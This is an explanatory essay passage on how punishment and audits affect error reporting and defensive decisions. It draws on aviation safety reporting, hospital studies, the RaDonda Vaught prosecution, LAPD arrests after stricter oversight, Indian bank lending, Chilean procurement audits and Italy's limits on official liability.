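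This objection applies to the loan officer too. Suppose the bank loses $6,000 when a borrower defaults and earns $800 when he repays. For the bank, a bad loan is then 7.5 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, and the best threshold is about 0.118. With the detection rates used above, a penalty of 10 lowers it only to about 0.114. But if the bank detected 99 percent of bad loans and 1 percent of wrong refusals, the same penalty would roughly halve her threshold. Counting the harm to the refused applicant would also make the distortion larger, because it makes wrong refusals worse.

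Punishment therefore does damage only if the difference in how often overseers see two kinds of error is out of proportion to the difference in harm, and if agents respond more by changing their decisions than by improving their work. Evidence that overseers see one kind of error more often than the other is not enough to show damage.

Prendergast's model has a similar limit, because it treats a wrong grant and a wrong refusal as about equally harmful. Where a wrong refusal is far worse, it may be better to let clients decide, even if they sometimes ask for help they do not need. Prendergast's example is the emergency services, which send police officers or firefighters to people who call for them.

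## The case for protecting people who report errors

The person who made a mistake often knows about it before an audit, complaint or default reveals it. A loan officer may realise the day after approving a loan that she misread the borrower's accounts, months before the borrower misses a payment. If she tells her manager, the bank can ask for more security or hold back the rest of the money, but if she expects to lose her bonus, she has a reason to keep quiet and hope the borrower repays. The argument for protecting her if she reports the error is that the bank gains more from an early warning than from punishing her later.

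A plane crash in 1974 showed how valuable a warning can be. On 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Their airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Fear of punishment was not the obstacle in this case, but it matters once such a system exists and people have to decide whether to use it.

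### Just culture

The British psychologist James Reason set out the best-known version of the argument in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. He argued that many errors at work arise from conditions that could lead anyone to make a mistake, such as similar packaging on two drugs or a confusing chart. Dismissing the person who made the error leaves those conditions in place for the next person. A safe organisation also has few accidents to learn from, so it has to learn from near misses, which often only the people involved know about.

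James Reason thought people would report near misses only if they trusted the organisation to treat them fairly. Staff also lose trust when a reckless colleague goes unpunished, so he did not propose an amnesty for everything. In what he called a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without fear and know what conduct the organisation will still punish.

A common version of the idea separates honest error, risky habit and recklessness. It is associated with David Marx, who brought it into American health care in 2001. Suppose the loan officer types an income of $80,000 as $800,000. This is an honest error, and the bank should reassure her and make the form flag unusual figures. If she skips the required second signature because everyone in the branch does and nothing has ever gone wrong, she has a risky habit. Her manager should explain the danger and find out why the branch ignores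 the rule. If she strongly suspects that the accounts are forged and approves the loan anyway, she is reckless, and the bank should punish her even if the borrower repays the loan in full.

The punishment depends on her conduct rather than the result, which is meant to keep outcome bias out of the decision. But somebody has to work out what she knew, usually after the loan has failed, and a bad result can make a slip look like recklessness. Reason recommended asking whether another competent person in the same position might well have done the same. Staff also need to know the limits in advance. When Minneapolis Children's Hospitals introduced blame-free reporting, its chief operating officer publicised what the hospital would still punish, including reckless behaviour and alcohol use.

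The argument is weakest where it assumes that threats cannot prevent slips, since a penalty also gives people a reason to check their work.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no such powers, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

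A pilot who has strayed from his assigned altitude, for example, can report it on a form with his name and contact details on a strip at the top. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the pilot for more detail. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to him, keeps no copy of it, and destroys the original report. The most useful reports go into a public database without identifying details. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever can fix it, but cannot order them to act. NASA also does not verify what people report, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

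The rules appear in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may not ask NASA for reports or use them to penalise anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It can still act if it learns about an incident in another way, for instance from a controller. The stamped strip is then useful to the pilot because it proves that he reported. The FAA may still find that he broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if

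- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found him in violation during the previous five years; and
- he sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he learned or should have learned about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, without removing the names. The system therefore protects people who report near misses and minor breaches, but not people who report their part in a crash. Pilots who don't report a breach and are caught still face penalties.

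In its early days, the ASRS received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,840 a month. By April 2026, according to NASA, it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had received more than 2.3 million in total. It received fewer in February 2026, when airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

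### Compulsory reporting in Europe

Since November 2015, EU Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers, engineers and others in aviation to report any occurrence on an official list, normally within 72 hours. They can report other matters voluntarily. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report. Subject to national criminal law, governments also may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches they know about only from a report. People lose this protection for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

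The latest amendment, Implementing Regulation 2026/1821, took effect in August 2026. It changed which occurrences people must report but left their legal protection unchanged. FOD News, a trade site, reports that the amendment added a section on drones. *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security* (Papageorgiou, 2026) describes a new category for systems that behave abnormally after an information security incident, such as a malware infection. The amendment also removed some aviation security occurrences, according to EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency.

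A legal duty to report errors lets the authorities punish people for staying silent rather than for the original mistake. But they can do so only if they find out about the mistake in another way, so they still depend on trust to learn about errors that nobody else noticed.

### More recorded errors in better-led hospital units

The best-known evidence that fear suppresses reports comes from a study by Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who set out to test a different idea. She expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer medication errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper of the same name, describes the study's design and results.

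Edmondson studied eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units each day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They counted errors that injured a patient or could have. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists returned a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

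The investigators recorded between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and units that staff rated more highly tended to have higher error rates. Error rates had a correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with staff ratings of the unit's performance, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. The pattern became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for the severity of patients' illness, so sicker patients did not explain it.

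Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking matched the error rates closely, with one clear exception. Harvard Magazine quoted a nurse in a punitive unit who said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

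How the errors were found also supports this reading. Among errors found only through voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. Among errors that the chart reviews also found, it was 0.31, which could easily have been due to chance. If well-led units had simply made more mistakes, the charts should have shown a similar pattern. But eight units are too few to establish that the two correlations differ. The survey's measure of willingness to report also correlated only moderately with error rates, at 0.55, which did not reach the paper's standard for statistical significance.

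The study could not show that open units made fewer errors because, as Edmondson wrote, "actual errors are confounded inextricably with detected errors". She also did not assign managers to units at random, so the units may have differed in more than how openly they discussed errors. Experiments on concealment can test more directly whether people hide mistakes they know about, a question that also arises for AI models that report their own faults.

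### Reports are not errors

Report counts can mislead badly. Suppose nurses on a ward that punishes mistakes make 100 errors in a year and report 20 percent of them, while nurses on a ward that protects reporters make 80 and report 50 percent. The second ward would have 40 reports and the first only 20, even though nurses on the second ward made fewer errors.

| | Errors | Share reported | Reports |
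|---|---|---|---|
| Ward that punishes mistakes | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Ward that protects reporters | 80 | 50% | 40 |

The protective ward makes a fifth fewer errors but files twice as many reports. A hospital director who sees only the reports will think it is the more dangerous ward. If he then criticises its manager, he gives her a reason to discourage reporting.

The number of reports is the number of errors multiplied by the share that nurses report. The director could estimate that share by having somebody check a sample of charts. Suppose the check finds 30 errors on the punitive ward, of which the nurses had reported 6. That suggests a reporting rate of 20 percent, and dividing the ward's 20 reports by 0.2 gives about 100 errors. This method assumes that nurses are as likely to report errors that show up in the charts as errors that don't. If they keep some errors out of both the charts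 and the reports, the estimate will be too low.

The same uncertainty affects real safety data. When reports to a business aviation programme fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs it, suggested that improved safety or the season might explain the drop, but warned that fewer employees might be taking part, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). The number of reports also depends on how much flying there is. Reports to the ASRS fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

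The rules can also affect which errors people report. The ASRS waiver is most useful to a pilot who thinks the FAA has already noticed his mistake, so ASRS records may overrepresent incidents that radar or a controller could detect.

### Negligence and the claims of victims

Critics object that protection shelters careless people. If a loan officer can avoid every penalty by reporting her mistakes, she has less reason to read the accounts carefully. Victims may also want more than a promise that the organisation will learn. The family of a patient who has died may want compensation, a public account of what happened, and assurance that the nurse who made the error will not treat anyone else.

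Defenders of just culture reply that it still allows punishment for recklessness. A hospital can also compensate a family without punishing the nurse. And the confidentiality that protects her report need not cover the event, so investigators can still use charts, witnesses and equipment records. The reply is weaker when the report is the only evidence, because the family may learn nothing unless the hospital tells them. However, the nurse might never have written the report without protection.

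Organisations can also reduce the penalty for people who report their errors, rather than remove it entirely. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this approach in law enforcement in 1994. Suppose a bank finds 20 percent of the errors that its officers don't report and takes $5,000 from an officer's bonus for each one it finds. An officer who doesn't report an error then loses $1,000 on average. If she would lose only $900 by reporting it, she has a financial reason to report it and almost as much reason as before to avoid making it.

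If the bank finds only 1 percent of unreported errors, staying quiet costs her $50 on average, so even a $100 penalty for reporting makes silence cheaper. The bank has to protect her almost completely if it wants her to report. Doing so weakens deterrence very little, because a penalty she was very unlikely to pay gave her little reason to be careful. The case for protection is therefore strongest where the person who made the mistake is usually the only one who knows about it.

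### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, had no such protection. In December 2017, she was supposed to give a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, the sedative Versed. She typed "ve" into the search field of an electronic medicine cabinet, overrode its controls and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses muscles. Murphey died. Vaught reported the mistake promptly.

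The state health department first decided that the case "did not merit further action" (Farmer, 2023, *Former TN nurse sentenced for fatal dosing error seeks license return*). It later reopened the complaint, and the nursing board revoked RaDonda Vaught's licence in July 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison, but the judge gave her three years' probation and the chance to have the conviction erased, according to Working Nurse. In March 2025 she lost an appeal to get her licence back (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tennessee court denies RaDonda Vaught's bid to reinstate nursing license*).

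Her defenders considered it an honest mistake that the cabinet had made easy to make. Nurses commonly used the override, and another nurse could have made the same search. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, objected to the loss of her licence, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Tennessee Board of Nursing’s unjust decision to revoke nurse’s license*. Prosecutors argued that she had ignored several warnings. The vial's cap identified the drug as a paralysing agent, and the drug was a powder that she had to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid.

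Prosecutors had charged Vaught with reckless homicide, but the jury convicted her of the lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person should have known about it but did not. The jury did not find Vaught reckless, so a rule that punishes only recklessness would have spared her. The European aviation rules might not have, because they deny protection to people who seriously disregard an obvious risk. The American system would not have protected her if a patient's death counted as an accident. Protecting nurses in her position would mean giving them more protection than American pilots get.

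Nurses around the country rallied for Vaught and said that the risk of prison made their work intolerable. Their protests are evidence of fear, but do not show how many errors went unreported because of the case. A fall in error reports after the trial would not settle this, because nurses might have become more careful. Vaught has since become a sought-after public speaker (Farmer, 2026, *A nurse found guilty of negligent homicide is now a sought-after speaker*).

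### Does protection reduce harm?

The evidence that protection encourages reporting is stronger than the evidence that it reduces harm. Some reports to the ASRS have led to fixes. After one report, according to NASA, an FAA office confirmed that two charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them. Such cases don't show how many accidents the system has prevented, a number that NASA calls "unknowable". Flying has become safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better aircraft and collision warnings, and no comparable country differed only in punishing pilots who reported.

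The business aviation programme has a similar problem. ACSF (2026) concluded that the programme's reports help show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed.

Infection Control Today describes a study of nurses in which teams reported more errors and made fewer treatment errors when their managers' actions matched what they said about safety. Defenders of protection would expect both results. But the study relied on surveys, and managers who take safety seriously may improve care in ways unrelated to punishment. Chang and Mark (2011), in *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing*, noted that little was known about how a climate of learning from errors helps to reduce them.

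Protecting staff also cannot produce improvements if they have no time to act on what they know. Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses in nine hospitals and found that they worked around 93 percent of failures, such as missing supplies. The nurses told someone who might address the cause in only 7 percent of cases. Most of these failures were not the nurses' own mistakes, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain much of why they rarely reported them. The nurses were busy, and their hospitals expected them to solve problems on their own.

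## Do supervised people avoid decisions?

Protected reporting does little to reveal when people avoid a decision, for example by refusing a good loan. Researchers therefore look for cases where oversight became stricter or looser for some people but not others, and count what each group did afterwards.

### Police who drove past

In the late 1990s, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) learned that members of its Rampart anti-gang squad had committed serious crimes. One officer had robbed a bank and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions. In 1998 the department responded by requiring Internal Affairs to investigate every complaint against an officer. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) examines how officers reacted.

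Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, then dismissed 60 in 1998. Complaints also hurt officers who had done nothing wrong. An investigation took 8.8 months on average in 1999, and the department would not promote or transfer anyone with an open complaint.

Between 1998 and 2002, the number of arrests per recorded crime fell by 40 percent. Officers would cruise down a street without stopping to deal with anybody, which they called "drive and wave". In November 2002 the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. The department upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002 and 916 in the first half of 2006. By 2006 arrests per recorded crime had returned to their 1998 level.

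The 2002 change is better evidence than the 1998 rule, which followed a scandal. A scandal can reduce arrests by making witnesses less willing to help the police. The 2002 change came from a backlog of paperwork, and the department did not publicise it, so it probably did not change how the public behaved. Prendergast also compared the LAPD with the county sheriff's department, which polices nearby areas with similar populations and did not change its oversight. The sheriff's department's arrests per crime varied by no more than 4 percent after 1998. Even the nine sheriff's stations surrounded by LAPD territory showed no comparable swing.

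The size of the fall in arrests per crime is less certain. The 40 percent figure includes minor offences. For serious crimes, the rate fell by 29 percent and recovered only about half of that. When Prendergast used the sheriff's stations as a comparison group and allowed for differences between stations and types of crime, the average fall for serious cases was between 12 and 26 percent. The arrest records start in 1997, so they cannot show whether arrests per crime were already falling before the rule changed.

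Officers' accounts fit the arrest figures. In a 2003 survey, over 90 percent agreed that the threat of complaints kept officers from being proactive on the street. Most officers hated the complaints system and had reason to exaggerate the damage it did, so the survey would be weak evidence without the arrest figures.

### Why a lawful stop became risky

An officer in Prendergast's model can ignore a suspect, deal with him lawfully, or use excessive force. The suspect may complain about force, and the victim of the crime may complain if the officer does nothing. An officer who does not intend to use force will stop the suspect only if

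*b* + *v* · *D* ≥ *m* · *s* · *D*

Here *b* is what the stop is worth to him after the effort it takes, and *D* is the penalty if investigators find against him. The chance that they punish him for doing nothing is *v*. The chance that a lawful stop gets out of hand, or appears to, is *m*, and the chance that he is then punished is *s*.

Suppose a stop is worth 10 to the officer, the penalty for misconduct is 100, and one lawful stop in five looks like misconduct. If suspects' complaints succeed 20 percent of the time, the expected penalty for a stop is 4, so he makes it. If they always succeed, the expected penalty is 20, so he drives on. He would then keep making stops only if he faced at least a 10 percent chance of the same penalty for driving on.

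In practice, officers faced almost no risk of punishment for failing to investigate. In the first quarter of 2005, only 9 of the 71 neglect complaints that the department upheld were about a failure to investigate properly. Victims have little way of knowing whether an officer tried, because only about a fifth of serious crimes lead to an arrest anyway. Drug offences usually have no victim to complain, and drug arrests fell by about 45 percent, only a little more than other arrests. This suggests that victims' complaints did little to keep officers working on other crimes.

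In the model, investigating suspects' complaints is still useful, because tougher investigation deters excessive force among officers who would make the stop anyway. Prendergast suggests also randomly checking unsolved cases to see whether officers followed them up. He warns that body cameras could help or do harm, because they make suspects' complaints easier to prove.

### Were the lost arrests worth making?

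The drop in arrests was probably not entirely a loss to the public. If officers had been making some arrests through illegal force or on false grounds, the public gained when they stopped. Arrests rose after oversight eased, but so did harms that arrest figures don't measure. Recorded use of force per serious crime rose by about 35 percent, and street stops rose from 587,000 in 2002 to 874,000 in 2006. Between 2007 and 2009, the department upheld only 36 of 2,869 public complaints of unauthorised force and none of 800 complaints of racial profiling.

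On the other hand, arrests per violent crime fell about as much as arrests for less serious crime, so officers did not give up only trivial arrests. The largest fall was for homicide, from 1.08 arrests per killing in 1998 to 0.67 in 2002. But homicides rose by 49 percent over the same period, which implies that the number of homicide arrests fell by only about 8 percent. Most of the fall in the ratio came from the extra killings, and detectives may have had more cases than they could solve.

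Prendergast believes the police withdrawal contributed to the killings. Homicides did not rise in the sheriff's areas, and in LAPD territory they fell by 35 percent between 2002 and 2006. However, LAPD homicides had been falling faster than the sheriff's before 1998, so the two areas already had different trends. He found no clear effect on overall crime.

He declined to call the change inefficient, because people disagree about how much police force is acceptable in return for less crime. Arrest counts also don't show which arrests would have led to a fair conviction. The fall in arrests per crime was about 10 percent larger for the average Hispanic resident than for the average white resident, which could have meant less harassment, less protection or both.

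### Indian loan officers after a fraud

In banking, it is easier to see what people give up when they avoid decisions, because lending is the purpose of the job. In India, government-owned banks still supplied 71 percent of bank credit in 2006. Their staff are hard to dismiss, and staff pay rises mainly with seniority. But the law treats these employees as public servants, so a bad loan can lead to a corruption inquiry by the Central Vigilance Commission, a federal body. An inquiry can last for years, and a loan officer may lose a promotion during that time even if the Commission later clears her.

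Banerjee, Cole and Duflo (2009), in *Default and Punishment*, modelled an honest officer in this position. She earns a small reward for each rupee she lends and pays a penalty when a borrower defaults. She therefore chooses the loan size *k* that gives her the highest value of

*C* · *k* − *d*(*k*) · *τ* · *F*(*k*)

where *C* is her reward per rupee, *d*(*k*) is the chance of default, which rises with the size of the loan, and *F*(*k*) is the penalty. The remaining term, *τ*, stands for how closely investigators are watching. When *τ* rises, she makes smaller loans and prefers safer borrowers. The effect can outlast the scrutiny, because a firm that repays a small loan has proved less than one that repays a large loan. When the investigators leave, she knows less about which firms deserve more credit.

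To test the model, the researchers studied lending after the discovery of a fraud, when some officers had more to fear than others. In an average year, a branch had a 0.08 percent chance of reporting a suspected fraud. That chance rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year after a discovery and fell by about half the year after that. They followed over 43,000 branches from 1991 to 2006 and compared each affected branch's lending growth with its own past growth and with that of other branches in the same quarter.

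Credit normally grew by about 3.5 percent a quarter. In the quarter after a discovery, growth at the affected branch was 3.7 percentage points lower than elsewhere, so credit there stopped growing. After two years, the branch had about 20 percent less credit outstanding than if it had kept pace with the others, and after eleven quarters it had 21 percent less.

Fear may not explain all of the slowdown. Affected branches had lent unusually fast in the six months before the discovery, so part of the slowdown may have been the end of corrupt lending. An investigation can also remove staff or take up their time. The best evidence against these explanations comes from other branches of the same bank in the same town, which had not reported the fraud but also faced more scrutiny. Their lending also fell, but only briefly and by about 0.8 percent.

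The estimates are also less precise than they look. A branch's lending in one quarter is related to its lending in the next, and most of the paper's margins of error don't account for this. When the researchers corrected the main result for this, the estimates stayed negative, but three of the eight quarterly effects after a discovery could have been due to chance. A comparison using annual records showed a smaller cumulative fall, of about 8 percent.

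Officers also moved their lending towards industries where borrowers had usually paid on time. Other banks in the town did not lend more to compensate, so some firms probably went without. Banerjee and Duflo had earlier found that even fairly large Indian firms were short of credit and could have used more of it profitably. Officers therefore probably turned down good loans, although the data do not show what happened to the firms that were refused.

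### New loans for failing borrowers

The same fear that makes an officer refuse a sound borrower can make her lend more to a failing one. Suppose a firm cannot repay 100 rupees. If the officer records the default, she will certainly face a penalty. She could instead lend the firm 200 rupees, part of which it would use to repay the old loan. The firm might then recover, but it would have a 60 percent chance of failing again.

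If the penalty is 50 whatever the size of the loss, the loan officer receives a penalty of 50 for recording the default. A new loan has a 60 percent chance of failing and doubling the loss, so her average penalty for making it is 30, and she makes the loan. If the penalty doubles when the loss doubles, her average penalty for the new loan is 60, so she is better off admitting the default. Bankers use the term "evergreening" for keeping a bad loan alive with new credit. A flat penalty encourages evergreening because the officer can risk more of the bank's money without risking a larger punishment.

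Temporary scrutiny also gives her a reason to delay the loss, even if the penalty rises with its size. If investigators are in the branch today but will probably be gone next year, a default next year is less likely to lead to an inquiry.

Indian penalties do seem to have varied fairly little with the size of the loss. The Commission once published the punishments of 76 senior bank officials. It had dismissed or recommended dismissing only 21, and 46 had received a pay cut, although the sums involved at that level were probably very large. For junior staff, the inquiry itself was a large part of the punishment, and it depended little on how much the bank had lost.

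The evidence that officers made such loans is much weaker than the evidence that they lent less. The value of late loans rose in the year of a discovery, fell the next year and rose again the year after. The initial rise probably happened because investigators found bad loans that were already there. The model predicts the later fall and rise, because new credit would let failing firms survive for a year before some collapsed, but the fall could have been due to chance. The records also did not link a borrower's loans from one year to the next, so the researchers could not see whether a firm in trouble had received new money.

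Banerjee and colleagues suggest investigating an officer only after several of her loans look suspect, and punishing proven fraud much more severely. They warn that heavier penalties for large frauds would give the guilty more reason to bribe investigators.

The Indian authorities first tried to reassure bankers with clearer rules. In 1999 the Commission added a chapter on banks to its manual, explaining that not every loss had to lead to an inquiry. Lending still fell about as much after a fraud as it had before the new chapter. In April 2004 the government removed junior loan officers from the Commission's jurisdiction. The study did not test whether they lent more afterwards.

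### Chilean buyers and the audit checklist

A public hospital that needs beds cannot avoid buying them, but its staff may be able to choose a way of buying that is less likely to get them into trouble. In Chile, they can hold an auction open to any qualified firm or sign a direct contract with a supplier they select. The government had been promoting auctions, and the Comptroller, the national audit agency, assumed that its audits would encourage them. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that the audits discouraged them.

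The Comptroller gave each public body a secret importance score based on its budget, staff and similar measures. Medium-risk bodies that scored above certain cutoffs were more likely to be audited. Hospitals just above and just below a cutoff should otherwise be much alike, so a sharp difference between the two groups is probably due to the audits. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In 2011 and 2012, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points.

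Bodies just above the cutoff had a 7 to 9 percentage point lower share of their spending on purchases go through auctions, and a 6 to 8 point higher share go through direct contracts. More than half of the extra direct contracts relied on a claim of emergency, which is hard for auditors to disprove later. These figures cover new purchases, not the ones the auditors were examining.

These figures understate the effect of an audit, because crossing the cutoff changed whether a body was audited in fewer than a fifth of cases. Scaling them up implies that an audited body moved 38 to 49 percentage points of its spending out of auctions, which seems too high. The researchers warn against relying on that estimate, because the jump in audits at the cutoff was too small to support it. Their evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its size. The effect had roughly halved by the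 second year, perhaps because many of the comparison bodies had been audited by then.

The reason is the audit protocol, which had 53 checks for auctions alone, between 4 and 7 for direct contracts alone, and others that applied to both. To see what happened in practice, the researchers persuaded the Comptroller to run extra audits in 2015 and record every check on 105 contracts.

| Average per contract | Auction | Direct contract |
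|---|---|---|
| Checks made | 51 | 19 |
| Infractions found | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Infractions per 100 checks | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of a formal investigation | 24% | 12% |

Auditors found about 9 infractions per 100 checks under either procedure, so buyers were no more careless when they ran auctions, but auctions gave them more steps to get wrong. Skipping an auction without good reason was a more serious fault than a missing form, but auditors were less likely to notice it.

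An online survey in 2021 asked procurement officers what happened to colleagues whose mistakes were discovered. Fewer than 20 percent thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely, but 66 percent expected a reprimand and 45 percent expected harm to the person's career. When rating the whole experience, 73 percent considered it at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary for a year. Only 213 officers replied, or 27 percent of those invited, and the survey took place about ten years after the audits in the main study. Still, their answers show how an audit can frighten people who do not expect to lose their jobs.

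The survey also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that audits left buyers too busy to organise auctions, since the median officer spent five hours on an entire audit. Buyers had no reason to feel safe for a while afterwards either, because audited bodies were no less likely to face another audit the following year.

Officials can hold fewer auctions and still buy well. Gerardino and colleagues cite several studies in which giving officials more discretion improved results, especially in countries with capable governments, and Chile's government is capable. But the shift away from auctions in Chile does not look like good use of discretion. Large firms, firms from other regions and firms that had not sold to the same body before all became less likely to win contracts. Prices rose by 10 to 15 percent in the one group of products where the researchers could measure them. That group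 is a small and unusual part of public spending, because it includes only goods sold in clear units, such as litres, and only those for which buyers had changed procedure most.

The Chilean result can be consistent with the finding that audits reduced corruption in Brazil. Audits can lead corrupt officials to steal less, but an honest buyer who makes occasional mistakes can avoid punishment only by taking more care or choosing a procedure with fewer steps.

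Gerardino and colleagues propose making auctions and direct contracts equally risky for the buyer. Auditors could check a random sample of the steps in each auction. With 19 checks instead of 51, they would find about 1.7 infractions in an average auction, close to the figure for a direct contract. They could use the time saved to investigate whether direct contracts were justified. The Comptroller could also audit direct contracts more often, or reduce penalties for minor slips in auctions. The drawback is that more faults in auctions would go unnoticed. The researchers did not test any of these proposals.

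### How often managers protect themselves

The studies of police, banks and public buyers infer motives from changes in behaviour. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration directly. They defined a defensive decision and asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17 percent reported five or more.

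It is hard to say how typical these managers were. The administration had about 20,000 managers, but most never received the invitation, which relied on each level passing it down to the next. The researchers think the true figure is higher, because people tend to underreport such behaviour and bosses with something to hide may not have forwarded the invitation. But managers frustrated by defensive decisions may also have been keener to reply. And a decision can have a defensive component without the manager having chosen a worse option.

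Some managers also gave examples in which they were protecting themselves from unpleasantness or extra work rather than from punishment for an error, so removing penalties might not have changed what they did. Conflict avoidance accounted for 35 percent of the examples, and pressure from superiors for 19 percent. One manager kept a senior colleague who he was fairly sure would damage the team, because he wanted to avoid a conflict. Services stalled for 16 months and staff looked for other jobs. Another team kept a bad IT contractor because nobody made the effort to find a better one.

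Managers who said their teams looked for the causes of failures instead of someone to blame reported fewer defensive decisions. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and each manager answered both questions in the same questionnaire. Unhappy managers may take a gloomy view of both their teams and their own decisions. Artinger and colleagues note that an experiment would be needed to establish cause and effect.

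### Patients who cannot sue

In defensive medicine, doctors protect themselves by doing more than they think necessary, such as ordering a scan in case a patient later claims they missed something. Artinger and colleagues cite a survey in which 93 percent of American doctors admitted to this, and an estimate that it accounts for 30 percent of American health spending. The 93 percent doesn't measure how often doctors do it, so it would include a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year.

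Frakes and Gruber (2018), in *Defensive Medicine*, measured how much treatment depends on the threat of a lawsuit. Active-duty members of the American armed forces could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their families could. Both could sue a civilian hospital. When the military closed a base hospital, some patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. Service members who moved to civilian hospitals gained the right to sue, which their families already had. Comparing the two groups helps to separate the effect of that right from other differences between military and civilian care.

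Spending on hospital inpatients was about 5 percent lower when patients could not sue, and the researchers found no measurable harm to their health. Fewer diagnostic tests seem to account for much of the difference, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study. If the extra spending did not help patients, doctors spent the money mainly to protect themselves.

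In the published version, Frakes and Gruber (2019) call the evidence "suggestive". The study could have missed a small harm to patients, and soldiers are younger and fitter than most people in hospital, so the result may not hold for frail patients. The 5 percent figure may also be too low, because a doctor who treats soldiers and their families on the same ward may order the same tests for both out of habit. Even so, it is far below the 30 percent estimate, and it suggests that a behaviour almost every doctor admits to can have a fairly modest cost.

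### Italy limits what officials can owe

Italy's Court of Auditors can order officials who sign contracts to repay public money lost through their gross negligence, and these claims can be much larger than the officials' salaries. Officials face no similar claim when the public loses the benefits of a contract they were too afraid to sign. Italians speak of "fear of signing" and call the resulting behaviour "defensive administration".

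In 2020, during the pandemic, Italy introduced a temporary liability shield for officials. Those who caused a loss by acting were liable only if they had intended it, but those who caused one by failing to act were still liable for gross negligence. In the threshold model, reducing the penalty for harmful action but not for harmful inaction should have made officials more willing to sign. It is hard to establish whether it did, because the shield applied across the country, leaving no obvious comparison group, and the pandemic changed public spending at the same time.

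Parliament extended the shield until 2025 and then replaced it with permanent limits. The Senate gave the reform final approval on 27 December 2025, by 93 votes to 51 with 5 abstentions, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The Senate approves the bill on the Court of Auditors*. Magistrates and opposition politicians protested that the reform would encourage waste and possible illegality, Reuters reported in *Italy loosens court control over public tenders, amid protests* (2025). Some critics see the reform and the earlier abolition of the crime of abuse of office as part of a wider weakening of controls, according to Negri's *Reform of the Court of Auditors*.

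The law has applied since 22 January 2026. It defines gross negligence more precisely, as a clear breach of the law, a misrepresentation of the facts, or a denial of facts that the record plainly establishes. An official who follows prevailing case law or the opinion of a competent authority is not grossly negligent, according to DLA Piper's *Court of Auditors’ authority reform enacted* (2026). Officials who handle public funds must also take out insurance.

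The law also caps what a grossly negligent official must repay at 30 percent of the loss or twice his gross salary, whichever is lower. LaPresse (2025) reports that Guido Carlino, the president of the Court of Auditors, said in an interview that the public would bear the rest of the loss and that officials would become more careless with public money. The Indonesian and Brazilian audit studies give his objection some support, since they found that officials respond to the threat of being caught. But those studies mostly concerned theft and rigged purchases, while the Italian cap covers negligence.

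How the cap works may matter as much as its size. An official who earns €50,000 would owe at most €30,000 for a loss of €100,000, and at most €100,000 for a loss of €1 million. Once the loss passes about €333,000, further losses add nothing to what he owes. An official who has already lost that much on a failing project would therefore have little financial reason to stop it, unless a court decided that he had caused the further loss on purpose. An Indian loan officer who faces a flat penalty is in a similar position.

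## Do supervisors intervene too much?
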